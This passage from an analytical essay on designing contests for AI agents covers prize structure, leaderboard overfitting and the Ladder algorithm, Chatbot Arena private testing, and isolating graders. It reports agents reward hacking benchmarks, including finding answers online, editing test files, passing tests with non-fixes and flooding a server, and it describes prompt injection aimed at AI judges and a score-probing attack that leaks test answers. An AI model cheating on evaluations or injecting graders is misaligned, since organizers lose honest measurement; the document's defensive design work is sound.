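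Qiu and colleagues recommend making prizes steeper as AI improves, but this may fail when AI is strong enough to make the ranking uninformative, which is when organizers need it most. The proof that steeper prizes reduce manipulation assumes that, for the most able contestants, the first unit of creative effort raises the score more than the first unit of mechanistic effort. That assumption is false when AI is this strong, so a somewhat steeper prize would only increase mechanistic effort. Qiu and colleagues also recommend tasks that depend more on judgment and unfamiliar problems, which seems safer because such tasks directly increase the return to creative effort.

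Competitions between autonomous agents may be closer to the uninformative case than competitions between people with AI tools. If most operators enter the same few models and add little expertise of their own, entrants will differ little in ability, and the ranking will have little to reveal. But operators can differ in how well they design the tools and instructions around a model, which would count as creative effort.

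To test the model, Qiu and colleagues studied nearly 1,500 scripts that contestants had shared from 28 competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests. A language model split each script into techniques and labeled each one creative or mechanistic. A stronger model confirmed only 63% of the creative labels, and the researchers used its labels where the two differed.

The average script contained 13.2 mechanistic techniques and 0.9 creative ones. Within the same competition, contestants whom Kaggle ranked as expert coders used about as many mechanistic techniques as others but about 0.4 more creative ones, an increase of almost half. They also scored 3.6 percentage points higher, on a measure where guessing gives about 50% and a perfect model 100%. Among contestants not ranked as experts, each additional creative technique was associated with a score 0.86 points higher, and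 each additional mechanistic technique with a score only 0.05 points higher.

These results fit the assumption that ability matters mainly for creative work. They are weaker evidence about manipulation today. The competitions ran from 2010 to 2021, before ChatGPT, when mechanistic work was slower and apparently did little for the score. Only about 3% of entries had public code, and the contestants who share code may not be typical. Most importantly, Qiu and colleagues did not compare competitions with steeper and flatter prizes, so their main advice about prizes rests on theory alone.

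### Quality that the score leaves out

A larger prize can reduce quality even if nobody manipulates anything. Suppose an organizer wants code that is both fast and readable and values the two equally, but the grader measures only speed. An operator has 100 hours of agent time, and each property improves with the square root of the hours spent on it. If the operator cares equally about both, perhaps for the sake of its reputation, it spends 50 hours on each. If a prize makes speed worth twice as much to the operator as readability, it spends 80 hours on speed and 20 on readability. Speed improves by 26%, but the total value to the organizer falls by 5%. If speed is worth three times as much, the split is 90 to 10, and the total value is 11% lower than with the even split.

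Economists call this problem multitasking, and the classic treatment is a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. The usual lesson is that when a score misses something important, weak incentives or even flat pay can work better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues cite the same framework to support stronger incentives. In their model, creative effort raises the score, so a larger prize rewards it too, whereas a prize for speed does not reward readability, however large the prize is.

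The example holds the agent's time fixed. With a larger prize, the operator might also buy more hours, which could make up for the loss. But the extra hours would go mostly into speed, so an organizer who cares about readability would do better to score it, even crudely.

### One prize or several

An organizer with a fixed purse also has to decide how many places to pay. Moldovanu and Sela studied this in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001) for an organizer who wants to maximize total effort. In their model, contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', and the highest effort wins. The organizer should give the whole purse to the winner if each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last. If each extra unit is harder than the last, several prizes may be better.

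A second prize encourages contestants of low and middling ability, who have little chance of coming first, but it weakens the most able contestants' incentive to try because they lose less by coming second. The first effect can outweigh the second only when extra effort gets steeply harder, because a larger first prize would then get little more effort from the most able contestants.

In a 2000 draft of the paper, Moldovanu and Sela analyzed a case with three contestants whose costs rise with the square of their effort. The best split was about 63% of the prize money for first place and 37% for second. Charging an entry fee to keep out weak contestants did not remove the advantage of a second prize.

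In many contests, the cost of improving an AI agent's score probably rises steeply, because each attempt costs the same but each further improvement takes more attempts than the last. Steeply rising costs favor offering more than one prize if the organizer wants good work from many entrants. They matter less to an organizer who will use only the winning entry, since a second prize takes money away from the contestants most likely to produce that entry.

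Splitting the purse also changes the return to manipulation. Suppose three equally good contestants compete for $10,000, and one of them finds an exploit that guarantees first place. Without the exploit, that contestant would win $3,333 on average. In a winner-take-all contest, the exploit adds $6,667. With prizes of $6,300 and $3,700, it adds about $3,000. But the second prize also gives a contestant who would otherwise come last a reason to use a weaker exploit, because reaching second place now earns $3,700 instead of nothing.

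### The number of rivals

The best field evidence on rivalry comes from TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve short problems. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analyzed 9,661 contests on 645 problems between 2001 and 2007. TopCoder divided entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, gave them 75 minutes to solve the same problems, and awarded prizes within each room. The number of people in a room varied partly because some registrants didn't show up, so Boudreau and colleagues could compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem.

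Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by about 5 points. The overall average was 283, so going from 15 contestants to 20 would lower scores by about 25 points, or 9%. Tournament theory predicts this drop when a larger field reduces each contestant's chance of winning. Almost all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the result may not apply to much smaller or larger contests.

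Adding contestants also raises the chance that one of them finds an exceptional solution. Boudreau and colleagues found that, on uncertain problems, this benefit outweighed the loss of effort. They judged a problem's uncertainty by how many fields of knowledge it drew on. One uncertain problem, about passing and shooting in basketball, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. Rooms with more contestants produced better winning scores on problems like this and worse ones on problems with a standard method.

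For AI agents, this supports large fields on hard, open-ended problems if the agents try different approaches, which many copies of one model may not do. The loss of effort may also be smaller, since an agent already at work doesn't obviously slow down when it has more rivals. But its operator may buy fewer runs or spend less time improving it.

The tournament model suggests that a larger field can make a powerful exploit more attractive relative to honest work, though Boudreau and colleagues did not measure manipulation. With a single $10,000 prize, equally able contestants and the same luck as before, one honest point is worth $282 in a field of two and about $93 in a field of 20. An exploit that guarantees a win is worth $5,000 in the field of two and $9,500 in the field of 20. Several contestants may well find the same exploit if they use the same model, and they would then have to share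 this gain.

TopCoder also shows that the prize spread includes more than cash. Only about a third of the contests in this format offered money, and TopCoder's executives saw little difference in performance between contests with and without cash prizes. Contestants cared about their public ratings, which companies such as Google and Facebook used in recruiting. An AI company may similarly value first place for the publicity, so a small prize combined with a prominent ranking may create a much larger spread than the cash alone.

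### Paying everyone who passes a threshold

An organizer can pay a fixed amount for each entry that reaches a stated score instead of ranking entries. Lazear and Rosen showed that a suitable threshold can produce the same effort as a contest. The payment can also be smaller than the contest's prize spread, because a rival's luck doesn't affect whether a contestant reaches the threshold. With σ = 10, a payment of about $7,100 makes a point worth $282 to a contestant who expects to land exactly on the threshold, while a contest needs a spread of $10,000 to do the same.

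The payment also affects weak and strong contestants differently. For an exploit that adds 30 points, the increase in expected winnings would be:

| Position without the exploit | Contest with a $10,000 spread | $7,100 for passing a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points below the rival or threshold | $6,800 | $5,800 |
| Level with it | $4,800 | $3,500 |
| 20 points above it | $800 | $160 |

Under a threshold, a contestant who will pass comfortably has almost no reason to manipulate, even if a rival does. In a contest, a rival's manipulation can turn a comfortable lead into a close race, which gives the leader a reason to manipulate too. A threshold also removes the direct incentive for sabotage, since nobody earns more when someone else fails.

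Setting the threshold is harder than ranking entries. Lazear and Rosen note that an error that affects every contestant equally doesn't change their ranking. If a grader is too harsh in one round, the best entry still wins a ranked contest, but everyone may go unpaid under a fixed threshold. As AI improves, a threshold that only excellent agents can reach in January may also become easy for ordinary ones by June, while a ranking adjusts automatically. Setting the threshold very high to allow for this progress is risky, since repeated failure seems to make some agents more likely to cheat.

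Paying everyone who passes a threshold also exposes the organizer to much larger losses. If 50 contestants find the same exploit, an organizer with a fixed $10,000 prize pool wastes at most $10,000, while one who pays $7,100 to each contestant who passes a threshold would owe $355,000. Organizers who pay by threshold should cap the total in advance or keep the right to retest entries before paying.

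## Leaderboards, feedback and the number of entries

In most contests, a contestant submits an entry, sees its score on a public leaderboard, and can keep revising and resubmitting it until the deadline. The feedback helps contestants find out what works. But every score also reveals something about the test, and every extra entry is another chance to score well by luck. Both problems grow with the number of entries, and AI agents can produce many entries with little effort.

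The usual defense is a held-out test, which contestants never see and which decides the final ranking. Kaggle publishes its test questions but keeps the answers secret, and it randomly divides the questions into a public and a private part. Contestants answer every question without knowing which part it belongs to. The leaderboard immediately shows their score on the public part, but their score on the private part, which determines who wins, stays hidden until the contest ends.

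### How scores reveal the answers

Suppose the public part has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and the leaderboard shows scores to several decimal places. A contestant can submit a set of answers, change one of them and submit again. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the contestant can learn every answer in about 4,000 submissions without solving any of the questions.

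*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a faster attack. The contestant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then answers each question the way most of the kept sets do. Each kept set is right only slightly more often than chance, but their errors partly cancel out in the vote. The gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of random submissions and n is the number of questions. On 4,000 questions, 1,000 random submissions would produce a score of about 61%, and 4,000 submissions about 71%. The same answers would still be right only half the time on the private questions.

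The attack needs only scores, so an agent can carry it out from inside a perfectly secure sandbox. An agent can also do a milder version without planning to, by keeping whichever changes raise its public score. This gradually fits its entry to the particular questions on the public test, which statisticians call overfitting, and the entry then does worse on new questions than its score suggests.

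### The Ladder

Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores. Blum and Hardt propose publishing a new score only when the improvement is large enough. Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses a step size η and handles each contestant's submissions as follows:

1. The organizer computes the new submission's error rate on the public test.
2. If this is lower than the contestant's published error rate by more than η, the organizer publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
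3. Otherwise the organizer publishes the old rate again.

The first submission gets a published error rate. Suppose η is 1 percentage point and the published rate is 30%. If the next submission has an error rate of 29.5%, the leaderboard still shows 30%, so the contestant cannot tell whether it was slightly better or much worse. If it has an error rate of 28.4%, the leaderboard shows 28%.

However many entries a contestant submits, the published rate can fall only about 1/η times (100 in this example). Every other response repeats the last published rate. This limits how many different entries the feedback could lead a contestant to submit. Blum and Hardt count these possible entries and bound the chance that any of them scores misleadingly well.

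Their guarantee concerns the gap between the published error rate and the true error rate of the contestant's best submission so far. With high probability, the largest gap at any point in the contest is at most proportional to

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Under Kaggle's method, the random-answer attack can produce a gap proportional to √(k/n). Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies that gap by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by at most about a quarter.

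The bound is loose for small tests. With 4,000 questions and 100 submissions, even the best choice of η guarantees only that the gap is unlikely to exceed about 20 percentage points. The experiments are more reassuring, because even when Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to exploit the Ladder, the resulting score was no more inflated than luck among the random submissions would explain.

Blum and Hardt ran this test with a version that sets its own step size. It publishes a new score if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question difference between the new entry and the previous best. If exactly one of the two entries is right on 400 of 4,000 questions, the new one must get about 20 more right than the previous best for its score to be published. Blum and Hardt also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions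 from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and only a few places in the top ten changed. Honest contestants would therefore have lost little in the ranking, although the Kaggle data cannot show how they would have reacted to seeing fewer new scores.

The Ladder has two known weaknesses. The first is that it assumes each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test must grow in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Blum and Hardt offer a more conservative variant that avoids this assumption by tracking the best score for each rank instead of each team. The second weakness is with small tests, for which *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting under the Ladder.

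### The luck of the best entry

Even if contestants learn nothing from their scores, an operator who keeps the best of many equally good entries still gains from luck. If luck follows a bell curve, the expected gain is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 entries, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. For entries that would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, this adds:

| Entries | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
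|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.1 points | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 14.9 points | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |

Cutting the entry limit from 1,000 to 100 removes less than a quarter of the inflation, and cutting it to 10 removes about half. Making the test ten times longer removes about two-thirds, whatever the limit.

*Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) used contestants' decisions to continue or quit in 57 Kaggle contests to estimate that a submission cost a contestant about $171 on average. A thousand submissions would cost $171,000 at that rate, whereas a thousand attempts by an agent would cost $420 at $0.42 each, the cost of the cheapest Brood War games.

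A held-out test removes the advantage of submitting many entries if each operator must choose one entry before final scoring. For example, if one operator submits 1,000 entries that are each 70% accurate to a 1,000-question public test, and a rival submits one entry that is 73% accurate, the first operator's best score beats the rival's about 86% of the time. If both then take a fresh test of the same length with one entry each, the first operator wins about 7% of the time.

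These figures assume that luck is independent between entries, which may not be true of entries built on the same model. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) cites a finding that ten agents built on one model have the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If luck in a contest were correlated that strongly, the inflation would be a little over half as large. The same paper cites an older test in which an agent won medals in 16.9% of Kaggle competitions with one attempt at each and 34.1% with eight. If the attempts had been independent and the competitions equally hard, eight attempts would have won medals in about 77%.

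### Why people on Kaggle overfitted so little

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In nearly all of them, the two scores rose together. If contestants had overfitted badly, private scores would have stalled while public scores kept rising. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores differed by at most about one percentage point.

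Most of the exceptions had small test sets or had public and private test sets that differed systematically. One public test set had only 90 examples. Another competition had about 4,000, but they came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

Some overfitting did occur. In many of the competitions, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions. Even small gaps can change who wins when the leaders are close. In Lemus and Marshall's 57 contests, public and private scores had a correlation of 0.99, yet the leader on public scores won only 29 times.

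Blum and Hardt offer an explanation for such mild overfitting. A contestant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder voluntarily. Contestants also submitted relatively few entries. Lemus and Marshall count an average of 16.5 per team, and about 40 among the more competitive teams. The Kaggle results are therefore good evidence about people who make dozens of submissions on large tests, but much weaker evidence about operators who make thousands, or agents that deliberately look for patterns in the scores.

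### What a leaderboard does for effort

An organizer could prevent the leak by publishing no scores until the end, but contestants might then work less. In theory, publishing scores could either increase or reduce effort, because a contestant who sees that a rival is ahead may work harder or give up. A contestant who sees no scores may stop too early.

Lemus and Marshall used their model of the 57 contests to simulate what would have happened if contestants had seen only their own scores. A public leaderboard increased submissions by about 21% and the best score by 1.7% on average. The increase came from the stronger contestants. In about a fifth of the contests, the leaderboard lowered the best score.

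They also ran an experiment with 220 students in 44 small contests, each with a $50 gift card as its prize. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had a leaderboard. Those contests averaged about 39 submissions, compared with 8 in the others, and their best scores were higher. The contests without a leaderboard gave students no feedback, so some of this large effect may come from students seeing their own scores rather than their rivals' scores.

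The benefit probably shrinks for AI agents, because their entries cost little. In Lemus and Marshall's model, the leaderboard increased submissions more when each one cost more relative to the prize. If submissions were free, contestants would keep submitting regardless of what the leaderboard showed. Low-cost entries therefore weaken the main argument for a public leaderboard, and they also cause it to leak more information.

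The feedback an agent uses to find its mistakes doesn't have to come from the test that decides the prize. Organizers can supply practice tasks with answers and let agents score themselves as often as they like. Organizers can also delay the leaderboard. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) finds that the design that maximizes effort withholds feedback early on and then reveals successes as they happen. The paper's model does not include manipulation, but a period without feedback would also reduce how much agents can learn about the test from their scores.

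*Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) finds that prizes which depend on how the contest unfolds can significantly improve results. But if an organizer awards these prizes on public scores, entrants can win them by overfitting before the held-out test can expose it. To prevent this, each interim prize would need a new held-out test.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

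Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The platform turns the votes into Elo-like ratings. It pays no prizes, but a high rank is valuable publicity for an AI company.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the rating of the version they released. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions and Google tested ten. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the platform, so both sides of the dispute that followed had a stake in it.

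Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' ratings were within each other's margin of error. But a company that picks its best result gains from luck within that margin. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is roughly 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

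LMArena, which runs the platform, estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. More votes leave less room for luck, so this estimate is compatible with the experiment. Singh and colleagues' simulation produces much larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Either gain requires the versions to differ by much more than luck in the voting could explain. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the amount of variation between versions arbitrarily.

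The more important disagreement is about whether finding a genuinely more popular version counts as manipulation. LMArena argues that it is good to help companies identify their best model. That is reasonable if the organizer wants to know which model voters prefer and the company releases the model it tested. Meta's Llama 4 entry did not meet the second condition. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the entry to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version separately.

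Entering more versions can also give a company more user prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this result is weak evidence about Arena ratings because the benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge.

The platform, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 any model that Arena first tested anonymously has had its score marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. If Arena pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would still leave 60% of the inflation. Calculating the score from new votes alone would remove the inflation.

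Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena cannot stop a public model's test once it begins. A company that previews a model publicly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. But companies may still test several versions anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw versions. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit how many private versions a company can test at once, such as to three. Either rule would have restricted companies' choice of which results to publish, whereas the preliminary label mainly warns readers about that choice.

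### Hidden final tests in two agent contests

The CODS 2025 challenge shows how a contest can use a hidden test and still reward luck on the public one. Human teams wrote parts of AI agents that plan and carry out industrial maintenance tasks, all using the same language model. Each team had up to 50 attempts. The public test had 11 scenarios, and the hidden test had another 11 with unfamiliar kinds of equipment. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, describe the scoring. In each of two tracks, planning and execution, a team's score was

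0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × semantic match

The final score gave execution a weight of 60% and planning 40%.

Fifty attempts are far too many for 11 scenarios. If 50 equally good entries each pass six scenarios on average and their results are independent, the best will usually pass nine or ten. The organizers carried each team's best public entry forward, and the public score then counted twice as much as the hidden one. Passing one more public scenario in the execution track added about 3.3 points to the final score, while first and second place were 0.23 points apart.

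The limit also hurt honest teams. Of the 300 attempts, 53 failed format checks but still counted toward a team's limit of 50. The organizers offered a few local practice scenarios to help teams catch such errors before submitting. A lower limit on scored attempts would be fairer if format failures did not count.

The semantic match was supposed to count for 10% of the track score. But the test scores ran from 0 to 100 and the match from 0 to 1, so the match added at most 0.05 points. Putting them on the same scale would have reversed first and second place. An organizer can catch such mistakes by running the formula on invented results before the contest opens.

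In the planning track, the average score fell from 54.0 on the public test to 42.7 on the hidden one. In the execution track, the average hardly changed, but the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13 across 13 teams. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance. The data are too limited to support that conclusion, because with 13 teams the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. With 11 scenarios, luck alone typically moves a score by about 15 points, which could hide a real relationship.

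The 2024 Concordia contest separated feedback from the final result more clearly. Contestants wrote code around a language model to produce agents that cooperate in situations such as haggling and collective action. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) explains that contestants received feedback on public scenarios during a development phase. The organizers then ranked the final agents in new scenarios, and the top five played one another to decide the winner. A high development score therefore brought no reward by itself, and an agent that had merely adapted to the public scenarios would still have had to succeed in unfamiliar ones.

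### Whether agents overfit more than people

Evidence from 2026 is worrying but does not settle whether agents overfit more than people. The CODS entrants were people building agents, and the hidden scenarios differed from the public ones by design, so a lower hidden score could come from overfitting, harder tasks or an agent's difficulty with unfamiliar equipment. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a Kaggle contestant reports that the submission with the best public score, 0.856, scored 0.832 on the private test. The contestant's best private score, 0.860, came from a submission that ranked in the middle on public score. This is one person's record, and the top public submission dropped by only 2.4 percentage points.

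Small test sets may be a bigger problem than anything particular to agents. Agent tasks are slow and expensive to build, so contests often have dozens of them, not the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that when two agents rank close together on a public leaderboard, their ranks often do not show which is better. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging agents by how well their rank on familiar tasks predicts their rank on new ones. That would help an organizer check whether a leaderboard is informative, but it also requires new tasks.

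Even a hidden test becomes less reliable if organizers reuse it. By 2024 the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). In the extreme case where 10,000 equally good entries each have an independent 50% chance of solving each task, luck alone would raise the top score to about 69 out of 100.

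For agent contests, organizers should therefore reserve most of their scarce tasks for a final test that they use once, and give feedback on practice tasks that are cheaper to make. Each operator should choose one entry before the final test, and the prize should depend only on how that entry does in it. If the test is too small to separate the leaders, organizers can run them on more new tasks or split the prize among them.

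## Graders and judges: separation from the contestants

A held-out test works only if the agent can't reach the answers or change the recorded score. Even a perfectly isolated grader may be unfair if a contestant pays for the test or helps choose the judge. AI judges add another problem because they have to read the entries and can respond to features unrelated to quality.

### Eight flaws in agent benchmarks

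Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed known cases of reward hacking on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. They traced the cases to eight recurring flaws and drew up a checklist of 30 questions for anyone who builds a test. The flaws and the main remedies are:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
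| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share a machine, so the agent's changes affect the grading | Grade on a separate machine |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the solution in its files or online | Keep answers off the agent's machine and restrict internet access |
| Running answers as code | The grader executes text that the agent wrote as an answer | Treat answers as data and check their format |
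| Instructions to an AI judge | The judge follows instructions inside an entry | Mark clearly where the entry begins and ends, and fix the form of the judge's reply |
| Loose matching | The grader accepts any answer that contains the right word or number | Require an exact or nearly exact match for short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task, or ignores entries that crash | Run an agent that submits nothing and see whether it scores |
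| Trust in the agent's output | The grader believes a test report or score file that the agent could have written | Recompute the result from the submitted files |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | Grant only what the task requires |

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to find such flaws before contestants do. It directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. BenchJack first maps how the benchmark scores entries and where the agent's output enters that process, then searches for the eight flaws. Finally, it builds an exploit that gets the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's normal procedure and use only information and actions available to an agent during a run, so if it still scores highly, the flaw is serious.

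BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Most flaws affected either one task or all the tasks in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to the danger. The most damaging flaws were trust in the agent's output and poor isolation, each of which contributed to the main exploit on four benchmarks.

Patching worked well only where the basic design was sound. After a coding agent patched the benchmarks, almost all the original exploits failed. But BenchJack often found new ones when it attacked again, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair on those four. Within three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks remained vulnerable on each, and on two of them BenchJack found none. The same coding agent did both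 the attacking and the patching, so a different attacker might still succeed.

### Cheating in the US government's tests

BenchJack shows what agents could do if they looked hard for flaws. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the logs of its past agent tests for cheating, and people then checked the apparent successes.

Successful cheating was fairly rare. Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string. GPT-5 found a solution online in three cases and o3 in one. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix old bugs in real software. Out of 498 tasks, o3 solved two by reading a newer version of the code that already contained the fix, and o4-mini passed five with code that satisfied the tests but clearly would not have fixed the bug.

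Cheating was more widespread on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known security flaw to produce some effect on a server. Several models produced the effect without using the flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to trigger an infinite loop but instead took the server offline by flooding it with data.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string in at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly. Five models edited the test files in SWE-bench Verified, but this did not raise their scores because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

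These low success rates are not very reassuring for a contest. The models are old, and some newer agents cheated often in Phan and colleagues' tests. A contest may also attract hundreds of attempts, and one success can win the prize. The failed attempts suggest that the design of the tests, not just the models' restraint, kept the success rates low.

But Wang and colleagues found a flaw in that design. SWE-bench restores a list of known test files but leaves other files that the agent has added, and one such file could change the reported result of every test. The models in CAISI's logs apparently never found a working version of this trick.

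### Keeping the agent away from the grader

A safer procedure starts from a clean machine instead of trying to undo whatever the agent may have changed:

1. The agent works on a machine that contains no answers and no grading code.
2. At the deadline, the organizer copies the files that make up the entry and discards everything else.
3. The organizer runs those files on a new machine with a fresh copy of the test inputs.
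4. A program on another machine compares the outputs with the answers and records the score.

The fourth step matters because an entry is often a program that the organizer has to run. If the answers and the scoring program are on the same machine, the entry may be able to read or change them even though the agent is no longer running.

Internet access is harder to restrict, since agents often need to install software. CAISI had allowed access for this purpose when o3 looked up the repaired code, and K3 reached its answer key through similar access. Organizers can avoid the problem by installing the software on the agent's machine in advance. They should also search that machine for answers, since CAISI once accidentally left a Cybench solution in a configuration file.

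Before the contest opens, an organizer can test the grader by submitting an empty entry, a few deliberately wrong ones and some that try to attack it. If any of them scores well, the grader needs fixing. Running these tests costs much less than paying a prize to an entry that didn't earn it.

Isolation cannot make up for bad tests. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified and found that over half of the tasks it sampled had flawed tests that could accept incorrect solutions. An agent can pass such tests with an incorrect solution even from a fully isolated machine. Isolation would not have exposed Astra's StarCraft swap either. Someone has to inspect the entry or the agent's log to catch that.

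### Instructions hidden in an entry

An organizer can't isolate an AI judge in the same way, because the judge has to read the entry, and the entry may contain instructions to the judge, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested this by inserting a demand for the highest mark into exam essays. An AI judge with a simple grading prompt and no protection gave these essays an average of 6.43 more points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16.

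An entry that fools an AI judge may not need to address the task. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question. It had an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Judges in 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But AlpacaEval already corrected for answer length to prevent gaming, and the correction did not stop this attack.

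The evidence from scientific peer review is more mixed. In 2025, readers discovered that some researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a finding that such instructions can raise the average rating from 5.34 to 7.99, but in the paper's own tests they had no effect when the AI reviewer had been told to write a critical review. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports that hidden instructions clearly shifted the ratings most models gave but failed on some models.

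*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the hidden prompts from real papers and found no clear benefit. The AI reviewer still listed weaknesses despite an instruction not to. But it gave the two test papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without the prompt, so there was little room for improvement. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) uses a better method. It takes only papers that the AI reviewer first rated below 8, adds the instructions, and counts how many then reach 8.

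Organizers can test their own AI judge in much the same way, by adding various instructions to entries they know are weak and counting how many would now win a prize. This count is more informative than the average change in score, because a two-point gain matters only if it wins the entry a prize.

Several defenses make injection harder. The organizer can remove text that looks like an instruction, tell the judge to ignore any instructions in the entry, and have it answer a fixed set of questions instead of giving an open-ended verdict. The organizer can also extract specific claims from the entry and show the judge only those. Wang and colleagues also recommend checking the judge's scores against simple rules where possible. These defenses can still fail, so a large prize should not depend on one AI judge's unchecked verdict.

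### Length and order

AI judges also respond to features, such as length, that an entrant may not have meant as a trick. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 medical questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote it.

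Longer answers may be more complete, so this isn't proof of a bias. But Ansari and colleagues cite another experiment in which long answers still scored highly after researchers paired them with unrelated questions. A word limit is an easy precaution where length has no value in itself.

The order in which a judge sees two entries can matter even more. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked judges from four older families of open models to compare pairs of answers in both orders. The judges changed their verdict 55.4% of the time when the order was reversed. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict half the time, so the order must have influenced these judges to some extent. They chose the first answer about 78% of the time.

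An organizer can show each pair in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it would have left more than half of these comparisons undecided. A judge that reverses its verdicts this often is not much use for ranking close entries, so the organizer should look for a better one. Newer judges may be less sensitive to order. When Ansari and colleagues corrected for the position of each answer, their main result did not change.

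### Judges that prefer their own model

That main result was that all eight models favored their own answers. A model might rank its own answers highly because they really are good, so Ansari and colleagues compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model itself

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means that the model placed its answer higher than the others did. The average was 1.22 places. The figures for each model, some of them calculated from the published win rates, are:

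| Model | Average rank from the other judges | Average rank from itself | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
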